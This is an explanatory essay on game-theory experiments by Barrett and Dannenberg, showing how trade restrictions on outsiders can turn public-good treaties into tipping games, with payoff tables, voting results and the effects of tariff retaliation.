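# Experimental tests of tipping treaties backed by trade restrictions

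## Public goods, free riding and tipping points

A tipping treaty is an international agreement that a state is better off joining than staying out of only once enough other states have joined. Past that point, membership should grow until every state has joined. Members can create this incentive by restricting trade with outsiders, as members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer do. The idea comes from game theory, the study of choices whose payoffs depend on what other people choose, and economists have tested it in the laboratory with small groups of people playing for money.

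These treaties address a problem that arises with public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who did not help to provide them. National defence is the usual example within a country, while the ozone layer and a stable climate are public goods among countries. Free riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation to free ride arises when each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a contribution costs more than it returns to the person who makes it, and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that cooperation is harder in large groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows that the project will stop if he shirks, but a thousand neighbours will hardly manage it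 because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

### A prisoners' dilemma with five players

In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015), five players each start with 5 and decide at the same time whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs a player 5 and gives 2 to every player, including the contributor.

Each contribution costs 5 and produces 10 for the group. Each player ends with 5 if nobody contributes and with 10 if all five do.

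If the other four players contribute, a player gets 10 by contributing and 13 by keeping her money. If none of the others contributes, she gets 2 by contributing and 5 by keeping her money. The gap is always 3, because contributing costs her 5 and returns only 2 to her. Each player's best reply, meaning the choice that pays her most given what the others do, is therefore always to keep the money. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best reply to the others, and the only one in this game is that nobody contributes. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because any player could gain 3 by keeping her money instead.

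A game like this is a prisoners' dilemma because each player always earns more by not contributing, though all do better if all contribute. This holds whenever a contribution costs more than it returns to the contributor and less than it returns to the whole group. Here a contribution costs 5 and returns 2 to the contributor and 10 to the group.

No one free rides in the equilibrium, because there are no contributions to benefit from. The equilibrium also predicts people's initial behavior poorly. Barrett and Dannenberg point to decades of experiments in which many players contributed at first, against their own interest as the theory defines it.

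### The tipping game

A tipping game, also called a coordination game, has two stable outcomes, one in which nobody contributes and one in which everybody does. Barrett and Dannenberg turn the example above into a tipping game with one change. Contributors receive what they did before, but a player who does not contribute now gets 5 no matter how many others contribute.

| Number of other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
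|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma, contributing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Prisoners' dilemma, not contributing | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Tipping game, contributing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Tipping game, not contributing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A flat 5 may look odd for a public good, since an outsider breathes the same air as everyone else. But it can be a net figure. Suppose that every contributor also refuses to trade with the outsider, and that each refusal costs the outsider 2. That loss cancels the 2 that the outsider gains from each contribution, and the outsider is back at 5. (How large the trade loss has to be in general depends on what contributing costs.)

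A player's best reply is still to keep the money if they expect fewer than two others to contribute, and to contribute if they expect two or more. The tipping point is the number of other contributors above which contributing becomes a best reply. Here it is 1.5, where the two payoffs would be equal.

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, drew games of this kind in a diagram that Barrett and Dannenberg also use. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other players join, from none to all. The vertical axis shows one player's payoff, with one line for joining and another for staying out. In the prisoners' dilemma, both lines rise to the right and the line for staying out is always 3 higher, so a player does better by staying out however many others join.

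In the tipping game, the line for joining again rises from 2 to 10, while the line for staying out is flat at 5. The lines cross once. To the left of the crossing, staying out pays more, so members leave until nobody is a member and everyone gets 5. To the right, joining pays more, so outsiders join until everyone is a member and gets 10. These two outcomes are the equilibria. The crossing is unstable because one more or one fewer member causes the group to move away from it.

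The line for staying out can also climb, provided it starts above the line for joining and climbs more slowly. Schelling gives the example of a person who may want to carry a weapon if everybody else does but prefer to go unarmed if everybody else is unarmed. He also noticed that when both lines climb, a group of joiners can be large enough to be better off than if nobody had joined but too small to make joining worthwhile for the rest.

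The good equilibrium needs no enforcement because nobody gains by leaving it, but reaching it can be hard. Schelling describes people stuck at the worse equilibrium, "everyone waiting for the others to switch". In a theoretical paper on choices that reinforce one another, Heal and Kunreuther show that it is possible to tip a group from an inefficient equilibrium to one that is better for everybody.

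### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists rank the two equilibria in two ways to judge which one to expect. The payoff-dominant equilibrium pays everyone the most. The risk-dominant equilibrium is safer when a player cannot tell what the others will do. To find the risk-dominant equilibrium in the five-player game, suppose that each of the other four players is as likely to contribute as not. On average two of them will, and then contributing pays 6 and keeping the money pays 5. The equilibrium in which everyone contributes is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

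If the cost of contributing rises by 2 and nothing else changes, a contributor's payoffs drop to 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The tipping point moves from 1.5 to 2.5, so a player does better by contributing only if at least three others contribute, rather than two. Everyone contributing is still the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since it gives each player 8 instead of 5. But a player who gives each of the others even odds of contributing can expect only 4 from contributing, less than the certain 5 from not contributing. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore now the one in which nobody contributes.

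In the cheaper game, contributing is worth it for a player who thinks each of the others will contribute with a probability above 37.5 per cent. In the more expensive game, that probability must be above 62.5 per cent. A player who thinks it is lower is right to keep her money, but doing so makes the failure she expects more likely.

### Two games that look similar

The tipping game is easy to confuse with a threshold public good, which people get only if enough of them pay for it. Suppose that five neighbours want a footbridge that takes three payments of 5 and is worth 10 to each of them. If two neighbours have paid, a third gains by paying. A fourth payment would buy nothing, so once three have paid, the other two keep their money and use the bridge anyway. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the difference is that once the threshold is met, nobody wants to add to the good in a threshold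 game, whereas everybody does in a tipping game. In the five-player tipping game, the advantage of contributing grows from 1 when two others contribute to 5 when four do.

Chicken can also be mistaken for a tipping game. Players do better by joining while few others have joined, and by staying out once many have. In Schelling's diagram the lines again cross once, but the line for joining starts above the line for staying out and ends below it. Players therefore drift towards the crossing and stay there, with some in and some out.

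An ordinary environmental treaty with no penalty for outsiders can work like chicken. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, note that with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, such a treaty would have three members, however many states there are. The reasoning takes only a few steps if we assume that members decide jointly whether to contribute:

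- With two members, a contribution costs 5 and returns 4 to the pair, so they don't contribute.
- With three members it returns 6, so they do, and each of them ends with 6.
- If one of the three quits, the remaining pair stops contributing and the quitter falls to 5. So nobody quits.
- A fourth state would get 8 by joining. Outside, it enjoys three contributions without paying and has 11. So it stays out.

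### Why treaty designers want a tipping game

A treaty with three members might be tolerable among five states, but it would achieve almost nothing among nearly two hundred. Within a country, a government can tax everybody to pay for a public good, but no authority can do that to states. Nordhaus (2015) explains in *Climate Clubs* that states are sovereign, so treaties need their consent and are in effect voluntary.

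Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, also finds that coalitions stay small in his model of climate agreements. If countries are identical and nobody penalises outsiders, the only stable coalitions have two or three members, however many countries there are. With ten equal countries, each acting alone would price carbon emissions at a tenth of the efficient level, because it counts only its own tenth of the damage. If they form five pairs, the price doubles to a fifth of the efficient level and rises no further. Nordhaus grants that, in theory, countries that meet repeatedly and can punish each other for bad behaviour can reach better outcomes, but he thinks free riding gets in the way when there are many countries.

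His own remedy is to penalise outsiders with something unconnected to the public good, such as a tariff on all their sales to members. A trade penalty lowers the line for staying out. If the penalty grows with every new member, it also flattens that line, and if the penalty is large enough, the line for joining will cross it. Past the crossing, joining is in a state's own interest, so nobody has to compel it. Nobody joining is still an equilibrium, though, and a state that joins too early pays the cost and gets little back.

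We can't learn from theory alone whether people would choose to play such a game, or whether they would reach the better equilibrium if they did. Barrett and Dannenberg tested both questions in a laboratory experiment, circulated in 2015 and published in 2017, in which groups of five voted on whether to play a prisoners' dilemma or a tipping game and then played the game they had chosen. In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) introduced trade directly and let groups decide whether to make free trade depend on supplying the public good.

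*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries whose oversight of AI meets an agreed standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware. Each country that adopted these rules would make staying outside slightly more expensive for the others. Whether this creates a tipping point depends on how that expense compares with the cost of meeting the standard.

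## Choosing between cooperation and tipping: the 2017 experiment

In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2017 experiment, each group of five voted several times on which game to play. After each vote, the group played the chosen game for five rounds.

The results below come from the 2015 working paper, which is free to read. The *Journal of the European Economic Association* published the final version in 2017 behind a paywall, and some figures may differ. The payoffs did not change; Dannenberg's 2019 presentation of the published version at the University of Warwick, *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*, has the same payoff tables. Barrett and Dannenberg deposited their data with GESIS, a German social science archive, where they are free to anyone who registers.

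### The payoffs

N is the number of players, k is the number of other players who contribute, b is the benefit that each contribution brings to each player, and c is the cost of contributing. The tipping game adds d, an extra cost that each contributor pays, and α, the benefit that a non-contributor gets from each contribution.

| | Prisoners' dilemma | Tipping game |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | b(k + 1) − c | b(k + 1) − c − d |
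| Do not contribute | bk | αk |

The first column is a prisoners' dilemma if c lies between b and bN.

In the tipping game, a player earns more by contributing if b(k + 1) − c − d is larger than αk. Rearranging gives k > (c + d − b)/(b − α), where the right-hand side is the tipping point. Everyone contributing is an equilibrium if the tipping point is lower than N − 1, the number of other players.

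Barrett and Dannenberg set N = 5, b = 2, c = 5 and α = 0, and gave every player 5 points in each round so that nobody could end up out of pocket. They ran one version of the tipping game with d = 0 and another with d = 2, which are the cheaper and the more expensive game described earlier:

- With d = 0, the tipping point is (5 + 0 − 2)/(2 − 0) = 1.5, and everyone gets 10 if all five contribute.
- With d = 2, the tipping point is (5 + 2 − 2)/(2 − 0) = 2.5, and everyone gets 8 if all five contribute.

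I will call these the 10-point game and the 8-point game.

The first best, the highest total payoff a group can reach, is 50 points, or 10 for each player. A group can reach it in the prisoners' dilemma only if all five players contribute, even though each could get 13 by keeping her money while the others contribute. Full contribution in the 10-point game also gives everyone 10, and there it is an equilibrium.

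A group that chooses the 8-point game can earn at most 40 points. It gives up any chance of 50 in return for a second-best outcome that is easier to sustain, because no player gains by leaving it. A player who contributes still takes a risk, since contributing alone earns 0. As the previous section showed, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes.

The extra cost represents a common problem in treaty design. A treaty that limits emissions lets each country cut them in the cheapest way, but countries still face a prisoners' dilemma. A treaty that requires a particular technology usually costs more. But if the technology becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, each country will want to adopt it once enough others have. Dannenberg calls the extra 2 points an institutional cost and gives monitoring, courts and rules on fishing gear as examples. Barrett and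 Dannenberg compare the 10-point game to the Montreal Protocol, the 8-point game to MARPOL (the convention on pollution from ships), and the prisoners' dilemma to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

In this experiment, non-contributors get none of the benefit because α is 0. This rule stands in for the effect a technology standard or trade ban would have on them. Players do not trade goods, impose tariffs or decide whether to punish outsiders.

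This is a strong assumption. If non-contributors kept half of the benefit (α = 1), the tipping point of the 10-point game would rise from 1.5 to 3. The tipping point of the 8-point game would rise to 5, but each player has only four co-players, so the game would become a prisoners' dilemma again.

### The design

The players were 300 undergraduates at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 60 groups of five. Twenty groups chose between the prisoners' dilemma and the 10-point game, and another twenty between the prisoners' dilemma and the 8-point game. The last twenty played both the prisoners' dilemma and the 8-point game before voting.

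The players sat at linked computers and knew each other only by a number from 1 to 5. Each group kept the same members throughout. The instructions called the games "Game A" and "Game B" and mentioned no states, treaties or pollution. In each round, each player handed in either a red card, which counted as a contribution, or a black card. Before starting, everyone had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly.

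In the treatments that began with a vote, each group voted four times on which game to play, and three votes out of five decided it. After each vote, the group played five rounds of the chosen game, for 20 rounds in all. Everyone could see how each member had voted and, after each round, who had contributed. Each point was worth €0.10, so a player who got 8 points in every round earned €16, while a player in a group that never contributed earned €10.

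### What a vote can tell the other players

A player will see the advantage of a tipping game only if she realises that people will hand in different cards when the payoffs change. Otherwise, the prisoners' dilemma looks better. Its highest payoff is 13, compared with 10 or 8 in the tipping games. If everyone's cards stay the same, a contributor earns as much in the prisoners' dilemma as in the 10-point game and 2 more than in the 8-point game, while a non-contributor earns at least as much as in either.

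The public vote should make coordination easier. Suppose three players vote for the 8-point game. Voting for this game only makes sense if you expect the group to coordinate, so all three should then contribute. The two players who lost the vote can work this out, and because three contributors are more than the tipping point of 2.5, they should contribute too. Everyone then gets 8 points.

The three winners need the losers to follow this reasoning, though. Each winner knows of only two others who voted as she did, which is below the 2.5 needed to make contributing worthwhile. If both losers keep their money, each winner who contributes gets 4 instead of the 5 she would have got by keeping hers. This problem does not arise in the 10-point game, where two other contributors are enough. Barrett and Dannenberg think the argument from votes demands "an unusual degree of sophistication", and they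 expected some players to go by their first impression or to guess.

### Votes, contributions and payoffs

The table gives the number of groups that played each game after each vote, the share of players who contributed, and the average payoff per player per round.

| Vote | 10-point treatment: prisoners' dilemma | 10-point treatment: tipping game | 8-point treatment: prisoners' dilemma | 8-point treatment: tipping game |
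|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 groups, 21%, 6.1 | 11 groups, 99%, 9.8 | 20 groups, 39%, 7.0 | none |
| 2 | none | 20 groups, 100%, 9.9 | 18 groups, 24%, 6.2 | 2 groups, 90%, 7.2 |
| 3 | none | 20 groups, 100%, 10 | 16 groups, 26%, 6.3 | 4 groups, 90%, 7.1 |
| 4 | none | 20 groups, 100%, 10 | 11 groups, 10%, 5.5 | 9 groups, 94%, 7.5 |

When the tipping game paid 10, eleven groups chose it at the first vote and never switched. The other nine chose the prisoners' dilemma first, then switched to the tipping game at the next vote.

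When the tipping game paid 8, all 20 groups started in the prisoners' dilemma. Two groups switched to the tipping game at the second vote, switched back at the third and chose the tipping game again at the fourth. Four more groups switched at the third vote, and one of these later switched back. Another four switched at the last vote. The other ten groups never left the prisoners' dilemma.

Individual votes moved in the same direction. Support for the 10-point game rose from 57 per cent of players at the first vote to 91 per cent at the last. Support for the 8-point game reached 51 per cent at the last vote, but the working paper gives its first-vote support as 11 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (14 of 100 players) in a footnote. The lower figure is probably right, because a table in the same paper shows that an average of 4.5 players in each group voted for the prisoners' dilemma,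 which leaves about 10 of the 100 players voting for the tipping game.

In both treatments, a little over a third of players started out voting for the prisoners' dilemma and then switched permanently to the tipping game. In the 10-point treatment, 51 per cent of players voted for the tipping game every time, compared with 7 per cent in the 8-point treatment. Only 3 per cent voted for the prisoners' dilemma every time in the 10-point treatment, compared with 38 per cent in the 8-point treatment.

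Cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma collapsed. In the 8-point treatment, 62 per cent of players contributed in the first round, but only 5 per cent of those still playing the prisoners' dilemma did so in the twentieth. Players in that game earn an average of 5 points plus 5 times the share who contribute, so 60 per cent of a group must contribute to match the 8 points available in the tipping game. The 20 groups barely exceeded that share in the first round and averaged 39 per cent over the first five.

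The nine groups that chose the prisoners' dilemma over the 10-point game did worse from the start, with only 31 per cent contributing in the first round. The payoffs may explain why. A player who means to contribute earns the same in the prisoners' dilemma as in the 10-point game, so only players who mean to free ride gain from choosing the prisoners' dilemma. When the alternative is the 8-point game, a player who means to contribute also has a reason to choose the prisoners' dilemma, because she saves 2 points. I think a vote for the prisoners' dilemma is therefore probably a stronger sign that the voter means to free ride in the 10-point treatment than in the 8-point treatment, but the experiment did not test this.

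Groups that voted for a tipping game always coordinated. In the 8-point game a few players did not contribute at first, but everyone was contributing by the end of each set of five rounds. After every vote, groups in the tipping game contributed significantly more than those in the prisoners' dilemma. The difference in payoffs was only weakly significant after the second and third votes in the 8-point treatment, but highly significant after the last.

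### Push and pull

Barrett and Dannenberg think that a group in the 8-point treatment would switch to the tipping game only if its members were disappointed with the prisoners' dilemma and confident that everyone would contribute after the switch.

The evidence that poor results pushed groups out of the prisoners' dilemma is that no group chose the 8-point game without first trying the dilemma, and that players who had earned less in it were more likely to vote to leave. Groups that had contributed less were also more likely to leave, but the evidence for this is weaker. It rests on 54 group decisions, with an estimated effect of 6.97 and a standard error of 3.66. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.06, although the working paper marks it as below 0.05.

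A group could therefore lose by cooperating well, because doing fairly well in the prisoners' dilemma gave it little reason to leave for the tipping game, which paid more. Its members couldn't notice this because they had never seen what the tipping game would pay them. Going by the averages in the table, a player who stayed in the prisoners' dilemma for all 20 rounds would have made about €12.50, compared with €16 in a group that coordinated on 8 throughout. With so little at stake, some players may not have thought very hard about their votes.

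Part of the evidence for the pull comes from players' choices in the first round after a switch. Players who had voted for the tipping game were more likely to contribute in it than those who had voted against it. In the prisoners' dilemma, a player's vote made no significant difference, but whether she had contributed before predicted her choice.

Players also answered a questionnaire after the 20 rounds of play, so their answers reflect what happened to them as well as what they expected beforehand. In the groups that had tried the 8-point game, 84 per cent said they had very much expected the others to contribute in it. In the groups that never tried it, 38 per cent said this about the 8-point game and 30 per cent said it about the prisoners' dilemma, so these players seemed to think the rules made little difference to how people would behave. Still, 82 per cent of them would advise a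 new group to play the prisoners' dilemma. One typical answer was to recommend it and "wish them a more cooperative group than the one I had". A player from a group that had tried both games would recommend the prisoners' dilemma for people who know and trust each other and the tipping game for strangers.

It's not clear why some players saw the advantage of the tipping game sooner than others. Before the experiment, players reported their subject, years of study and school grades. They also played a game that measures strategic reasoning, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. None of these measures correlated significantly with how people voted.

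### Groups that played both games before voting

If a lack of confidence kept groups from choosing the 8-point game, groups that have played it should be more likely to choose it. To test this, Barrett and Dannenberg had 20 groups play five rounds of each game before they could vote. Ten groups played the prisoners' dilemma first and ten played the tipping game first. The order had no significant effect on how they voted, so the results can be combined.

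All fifteen groups that coordinated when they had to play the tipping game chose it in at least one of the two votes that followed. None of the five groups that failed to coordinate ever chose it. Only 8 per cent of the members of those five groups contributed in the prisoners' dilemma over the last ten rounds, so they had strong reason to leave it. They stayed because they had no past success in the tipping game to draw them back.

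Groups that did well in the tipping game did not always choose it right away, and only eight groups chose it at the first of the two votes. Groups that had done relatively well in the prisoners' dilemma tended to return to it and switched only after five more disappointing rounds. Two groups chose the tipping game, contributed fully, and then voted for the prisoners' dilemma in the last phase. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that these groups hoped to keep up their high contributions in a game that paid more for them. Nine of the ten players in these two groups later recommended the tipping game.

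By the last vote, 13 of these 20 groups were in the tipping game, compared with 9 of the 20 that had started by voting. Experience helped overall, but only for groups whose experience was good.

No group that had voted for a tipping game failed to coordinate, so the five failures need an explanation. Barrett and Dannenberg think the most likely one is that, without a vote, the players had no way to signal what they would do. They also mention that people may behave differently in a game they did not choose. I'd add that a group that votes for the tipping game has at least three members who favor it, whereas this treatment also imposed the game on groups without such a majority.

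### Would the trapped groups have gained by switching?

Barrett and Dannenberg describe the groups that stayed in the prisoners' dilemma as trapped, and claim that they "would almost certainly do better by switching". The obvious objection is selection. Groups that switched may have had members who were better at coordinating, in which case their success doesn't tell us how the others would have done. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019), in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of 39 experiments, list four reasons why a group that chooses a rule may behave differently from a group that turns it down:

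- The rule changes the payoffs.
- Different kinds of people choose it.
- The choice reveals what the others are likely to do.
- Having chosen the rule together may in itself make people more cooperative.

Only the change in payoffs would be certain to carry over to a trapped group.

Barrett and Dannenberg reply by comparing players who voted for the prisoners' dilemma and got it with players who voted for it but lost and had to play the tipping game. After the last vote, those who lost earned 7.3 points per round, while those who won earned 5.6. After the second and third votes, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. The result is much the same if we compare only groups that split three to two, which differ by a single vote.

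Ten groups switched from the prisoners' dilemma to the tipping game, and some of their members voted for the prisoners' dilemma both before and after the switch. Of these players, 75 per cent earned more in the tipping game. The difference between their payoffs before and after is only weakly significant (p = 0.06), but it probably understates the gain, because payoffs in the prisoners' dilemma were falling and would likely have fallen further.

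These comparisons show that people who distrusted the tipping game could do well in it if most of their group trusted it. They don't show what happens when most of a group distrusts it. The best evidence on that is the treatment in which all 20 groups had to play the tipping game, and players there did not at first earn more in it than in the prisoners' dilemma. The ten groups that started with the prisoners' dilemma averaged 6.6 points in it and then 6.3 in the tipping game. The ten that started with the tipping game averaged 6.8 in it and then 7.5 in the prisoners' dilemma.

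So a group without much confidence might not have gained from switching early. By the end, though, I think Barrett and Dannenberg are probably right about switching. After the last vote, players in the prisoners' dilemma earned 5.5 on average. Players in a group that switches earn 8 if it coordinates and 5 if it fails and gives up, so the group should switch if its chance of success is more than about one in six. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because some players lose points by contributing before the group gives up. Three quarters of the groups that had to play the tipping game coordinated, without any vote to help them.

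"Trapped" may also be too strong. The number of groups in the 8-point game went from none to 2, 4 and then 9, so groups were still leaving the prisoners' dilemma when the experiment ended. Of the eleven groups that remained in it, seven had voted three to two and would have switched with one more vote. In the 2015 abstract, Barrett and Dannenberg call the preference for the prisoners' dilemma a "mistaken and persistent tendency". They dropped "mistaken" from the journal abstract and added that the groups had fixed members and played for a finite number of periods.

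### How the result compares with the Dal Bó experiments

Two earlier experiments also let people vote to change a prisoners' dilemma, but the members of a group voted together and then played in pairs. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) let groups of four vote for a fine on any player who defects while her partner cooperates. With the fine, mutual cooperation became an equilibrium and paid as much as before, as in the 10-point game. According to Dannenberg and Gallier, 53 per cent of players voted for the fine. In the first round, 72 per cent of players with the fine cooperated, compared with 18 per cent of those without it. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (working paper 2013, published 2018) let groups of six vote for a change that lowered every payoff, but the payoff to defecting most, so that cooperating became the best choice whatever the other player did. Only 46 per cent of players voted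 for it, although 94 to 98 per cent cooperated in the groups that adopted it. When groups could vote again before each of five rounds, the share of groups that adopted the change rose from 55 to 90 per cent.

Support for the 10-point game began at 57 per cent, almost the same as support for the fine in 2010. The 2010 groups voted only once, so we don't know whether they would have changed their minds. Since all 20 groups in the 10-point treatment were in the tipping game by the second vote, I'd guess that most of the 2010 groups would have.

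The 8-point game had a cost, like the 2013 change, and groups could vote on it repeatedly, but only 45 per cent of groups were playing it after the last vote. I think the best explanation for the gap between the two experiments is that the 8-point game has two equilibria. In the 2013 experiment, a player who was tired of the prisoners' dilemma could vote for the change and cooperate without trusting anyone, because cooperating paid her more whatever the others did. In the 8-point game, she also had to believe that at least three of the other four would contribute. A state deciding whether to join a costly tipping treaty early would likewise have to believe that enough others would join.

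## How a trade penalty can make joining the best reply

In their 2017 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg built the penalty for outsiders into the payoffs, so players imposed no tariffs and outsiders could not respond to the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, made trade part of the game. Their theory, set out in full in the 2019 working paper, gives the conditions under which a trade penalty turns a prisoners' dilemma into a tipping game. These conditions are much harder to meet if outsiders retaliate with tariffs of their own.

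### Why trade is the easier problem

Suppose two countries each decide whether to put a tariff on the other's goods. A small tariff normally benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. Each country gets a if it alone imposes a tariff, b if neither does, c if both do, and d if only the other does, where a > b > c > d. Each country therefore does better with a tariff whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither imposes one than if both do, so this is another prisoners' dilemma.

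Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries can escape the prisoners' dilemma in trade because it has only two players, so if one cheats, the other can retaliate against the cheat alone. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an example. The United States put tariffs on steel imports in 2002 and kept them after the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground in the 2000 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

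Countries can't single out a cheat by supplying less of a public good, as they can with a trade penalty. If one country stops cutting its emissions, the others can respond by cutting less themselves, but that also harms every country that kept its word.

A trade agreement among many countries consists of two-player games, one for each pair of countries, so five countries play ten games. Suppose that members drop their tariffs on one another and keep them on outsiders. A country that joins h existing members gets b from trade with each of them and c from trade with each outsider, while a country that stays out gets c from trade with every country. Joining therefore adds h(b − c). The first country to join loses nothing, and each later one gains because b is greater than c, so Barrett and Dannenberg predict that every country will join.

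Trade penalties could be used to help supply a public good. In 2018 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, urged the UN General Assembly to sign no more trade agreements with countries that don't respect the Paris Agreement on climate change. People behave similarly in the laboratory, where Hauser et al. (2016) found that players cooperated less in two-player games with neighbours who had given little to their group's public good.

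### The linked game

In the unlinked game, trade stays free regardless of who supplies the public good. In the linked game, members of the agreement supply the public good, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on outsiders. Outsiders don't supply it, and they trade freely with one another.

Barrett and Dannenberg call this a coercive trade agreement. Its members deliberately harm outsiders to get them to join, whereas an ordinary preferential trade agreement lowers tariffs among its members, and any harm to outsiders is a side effect. Raising tariffs on outsiders gives members more leverage than lowering tariffs among themselves, because tariffs are already so low.

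The public good is the same as in the five-player example, but some of the letters are new because a to d now stand for payoffs from trade. A player who keeps her money has α = 5, and each contribution gives every player β = 2. N is still the number of players, and k is the number of other players who join. A player gains α − β = 3 by not contributing, however many others contribute.

### If outsiders do not retaliate

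If outsiders put up with the members' tariffs, the payoffs are:

- For a member, β(k + 1) + bk + a(N − 1 − k). She gets the public good, free trade with the other members, and the benefit of taxing outsiders who don't tax her.
- For an outsider, α + βk + b(N − 1 − k) + dk. She keeps her money, enjoys the members' contributions, trades freely with the other outsiders, and loses from the members' tariffs.

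Subtracting the outsider's payoff from the member's shows that joining is the best reply if

(a − b)(N − 1 − k) + (b − d)k > α − β.

A player who joins gains a − b for each outsider, by imposing a tariff, and b − d for each other member, by escaping one. Joining is her best reply if these gains add up to more than the 3 points she could have made by free riding. If nobody else has joined, she gains only from imposing tariffs, and if everybody else has joined, she gains only from escaping them. Which game the players are in depends on whether joining is the best reply in each of these two cases.

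| Does joining pay if nobody else has joined? (a − b)(N − 1) > α − β | Does joining pay if everybody else has joined? (b − d)(N − 1) > α − β | Linked game |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Prisoners' dilemma: nobody joins |
| Yes | No | Chicken: some join and some stay out |
| No | Yes | Tipping game: nobody joins or everybody does |
| Yes | Yes | Everybody joins |

The game can be Chicken only if the country imposing a tariff gains more from it than the target loses. This is unlikely between similar countries, because a tariff normally reduces their combined earnings.

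In the tipping game, the tipping point is

k = [(α − β) − (a − b)(N − 1)] / [(b − d) − (a − b)].

Suppose that b = 3 and d = −1 in a group of five. If a = 4, a lone member gains 4 points from her tariffs, 1 from each of the four, and gives up 3 points on the public good. When k others have joined, joining pays 18 + k and staying out pays 17 − 2k, so everybody joins without having to rely on the others to do so. If a = 3.5, a lone member gains only 2 points from her tariffs and would do better to stay out. But the tipping point is then (3 − 2)/(4 − 0.5), or about 0.3, so a single member is enough to make joining the best reply for all the others.

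Without retaliation, full membership can even be the risk-dominant equilibrium. This is so if α − β is smaller than (a − d)(N − 1)/2. (The working paper prints this inequality the other way round, but its own formula for the tipping point gives this one.)

### If outsiders retaliate

An outsider facing a member's tariff gets d if it does nothing and c if it responds with its own tariff. Since c is larger, Barrett and Dannenberg expect outsiders to retaliate whenever the rules allow it, and they don't think a promise not to retaliate would be credible.

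With retaliation, each member and each outsider are in a trade war and get c from trading with each other. A member's payoff becomes β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − 1 − k), and an outsider's becomes α + βk + b(N − 1 − k) + ck. Joining is now the best reply if

(b − c)(2k − (N − 1)) > α − β.

The left-hand side depends on the number of trading partners. A member trades freely with the k other members, and an outsider trades freely with the N − 1 − k other outsiders. Each of these partners is worth b − c, so joining increases a country's gains from trade only if more than half of the other countries are members. Joining is the best reply only if this increase makes up for the α − β that the country gives up by contributing.

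Setting the two sides equal and solving for k gives the tipping point:

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c)).

The first term is half the number of other players. The second is positive because α is larger than β and b is larger than c, so the tipping point is always more than half the other players. If exactly half of them have joined, a country that joins has as many free trading partners as before and is worse off by α − β.

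Staying out is therefore the safer choice. A player who gives each of the others even odds of joining expects half of them to join. Each payoff changes by the same amount with every new member, so her expected loss from joining is α − β, or 3 points, however much trade is worth and however high members set the penalty. As b − c grows, the tipping point moves closer to half of the others but never reaches it. In the 10-point game of the 2017 experiment, everyone contributing was both the payoff-dominant and the risk-dominant equilibrium. A linked game with retaliation can never have this property.

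Retaliation also leaves only two of the four games. If α − β is larger than (b − c)(N − 1), a country does better by staying out even when all the others have joined, and the linked game is a prisoners' dilemma. If α − β is smaller, the linked game is a tipping game. A country can no longer gain by joining alone, because its tariffs start a trade war with everyone else. In the example with a = 4, and with c = 0, a lone member gets 18 if the others don't retaliate and 2 if they do.

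With retaliation, a linked game that would otherwise be a prisoners' dilemma or chicken is always a prisoners' dilemma. A tipping game either becomes a prisoners' dilemma or remains a tipping game with a higher tipping point. A game in which everybody would have joined the treaty becomes either a prisoners' dilemma or a tipping game.

### The payoffs in the 2022 experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg allowed for retaliation and set N = 5, α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0. Trade was worth more in one version (b = 3) than in the other (b = 1). They assumed free trade in the unlinked game, so every player received 4b (12 or 4) on top of her payoff from the public good.

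| Number of other players who contribute or join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3, unlinked, contributing | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| b = 3, unlinked, not contributing | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| b = 3, linked, joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| b = 3, linked, staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| b = 1, unlinked, contributing | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| b = 1, unlinked, not contributing | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
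| b = 1, linked, joining | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| b = 1, linked, staying out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Take the linked game with b = 3, and suppose three other players have joined. If a fourth player joins, she gets 8 from the four contributions and 9 from free trade with three partners, for a total of 17. If she stays out, she gets 5 + 6 from the public good and 3 from trade with the one other outsider, for a total of 14.

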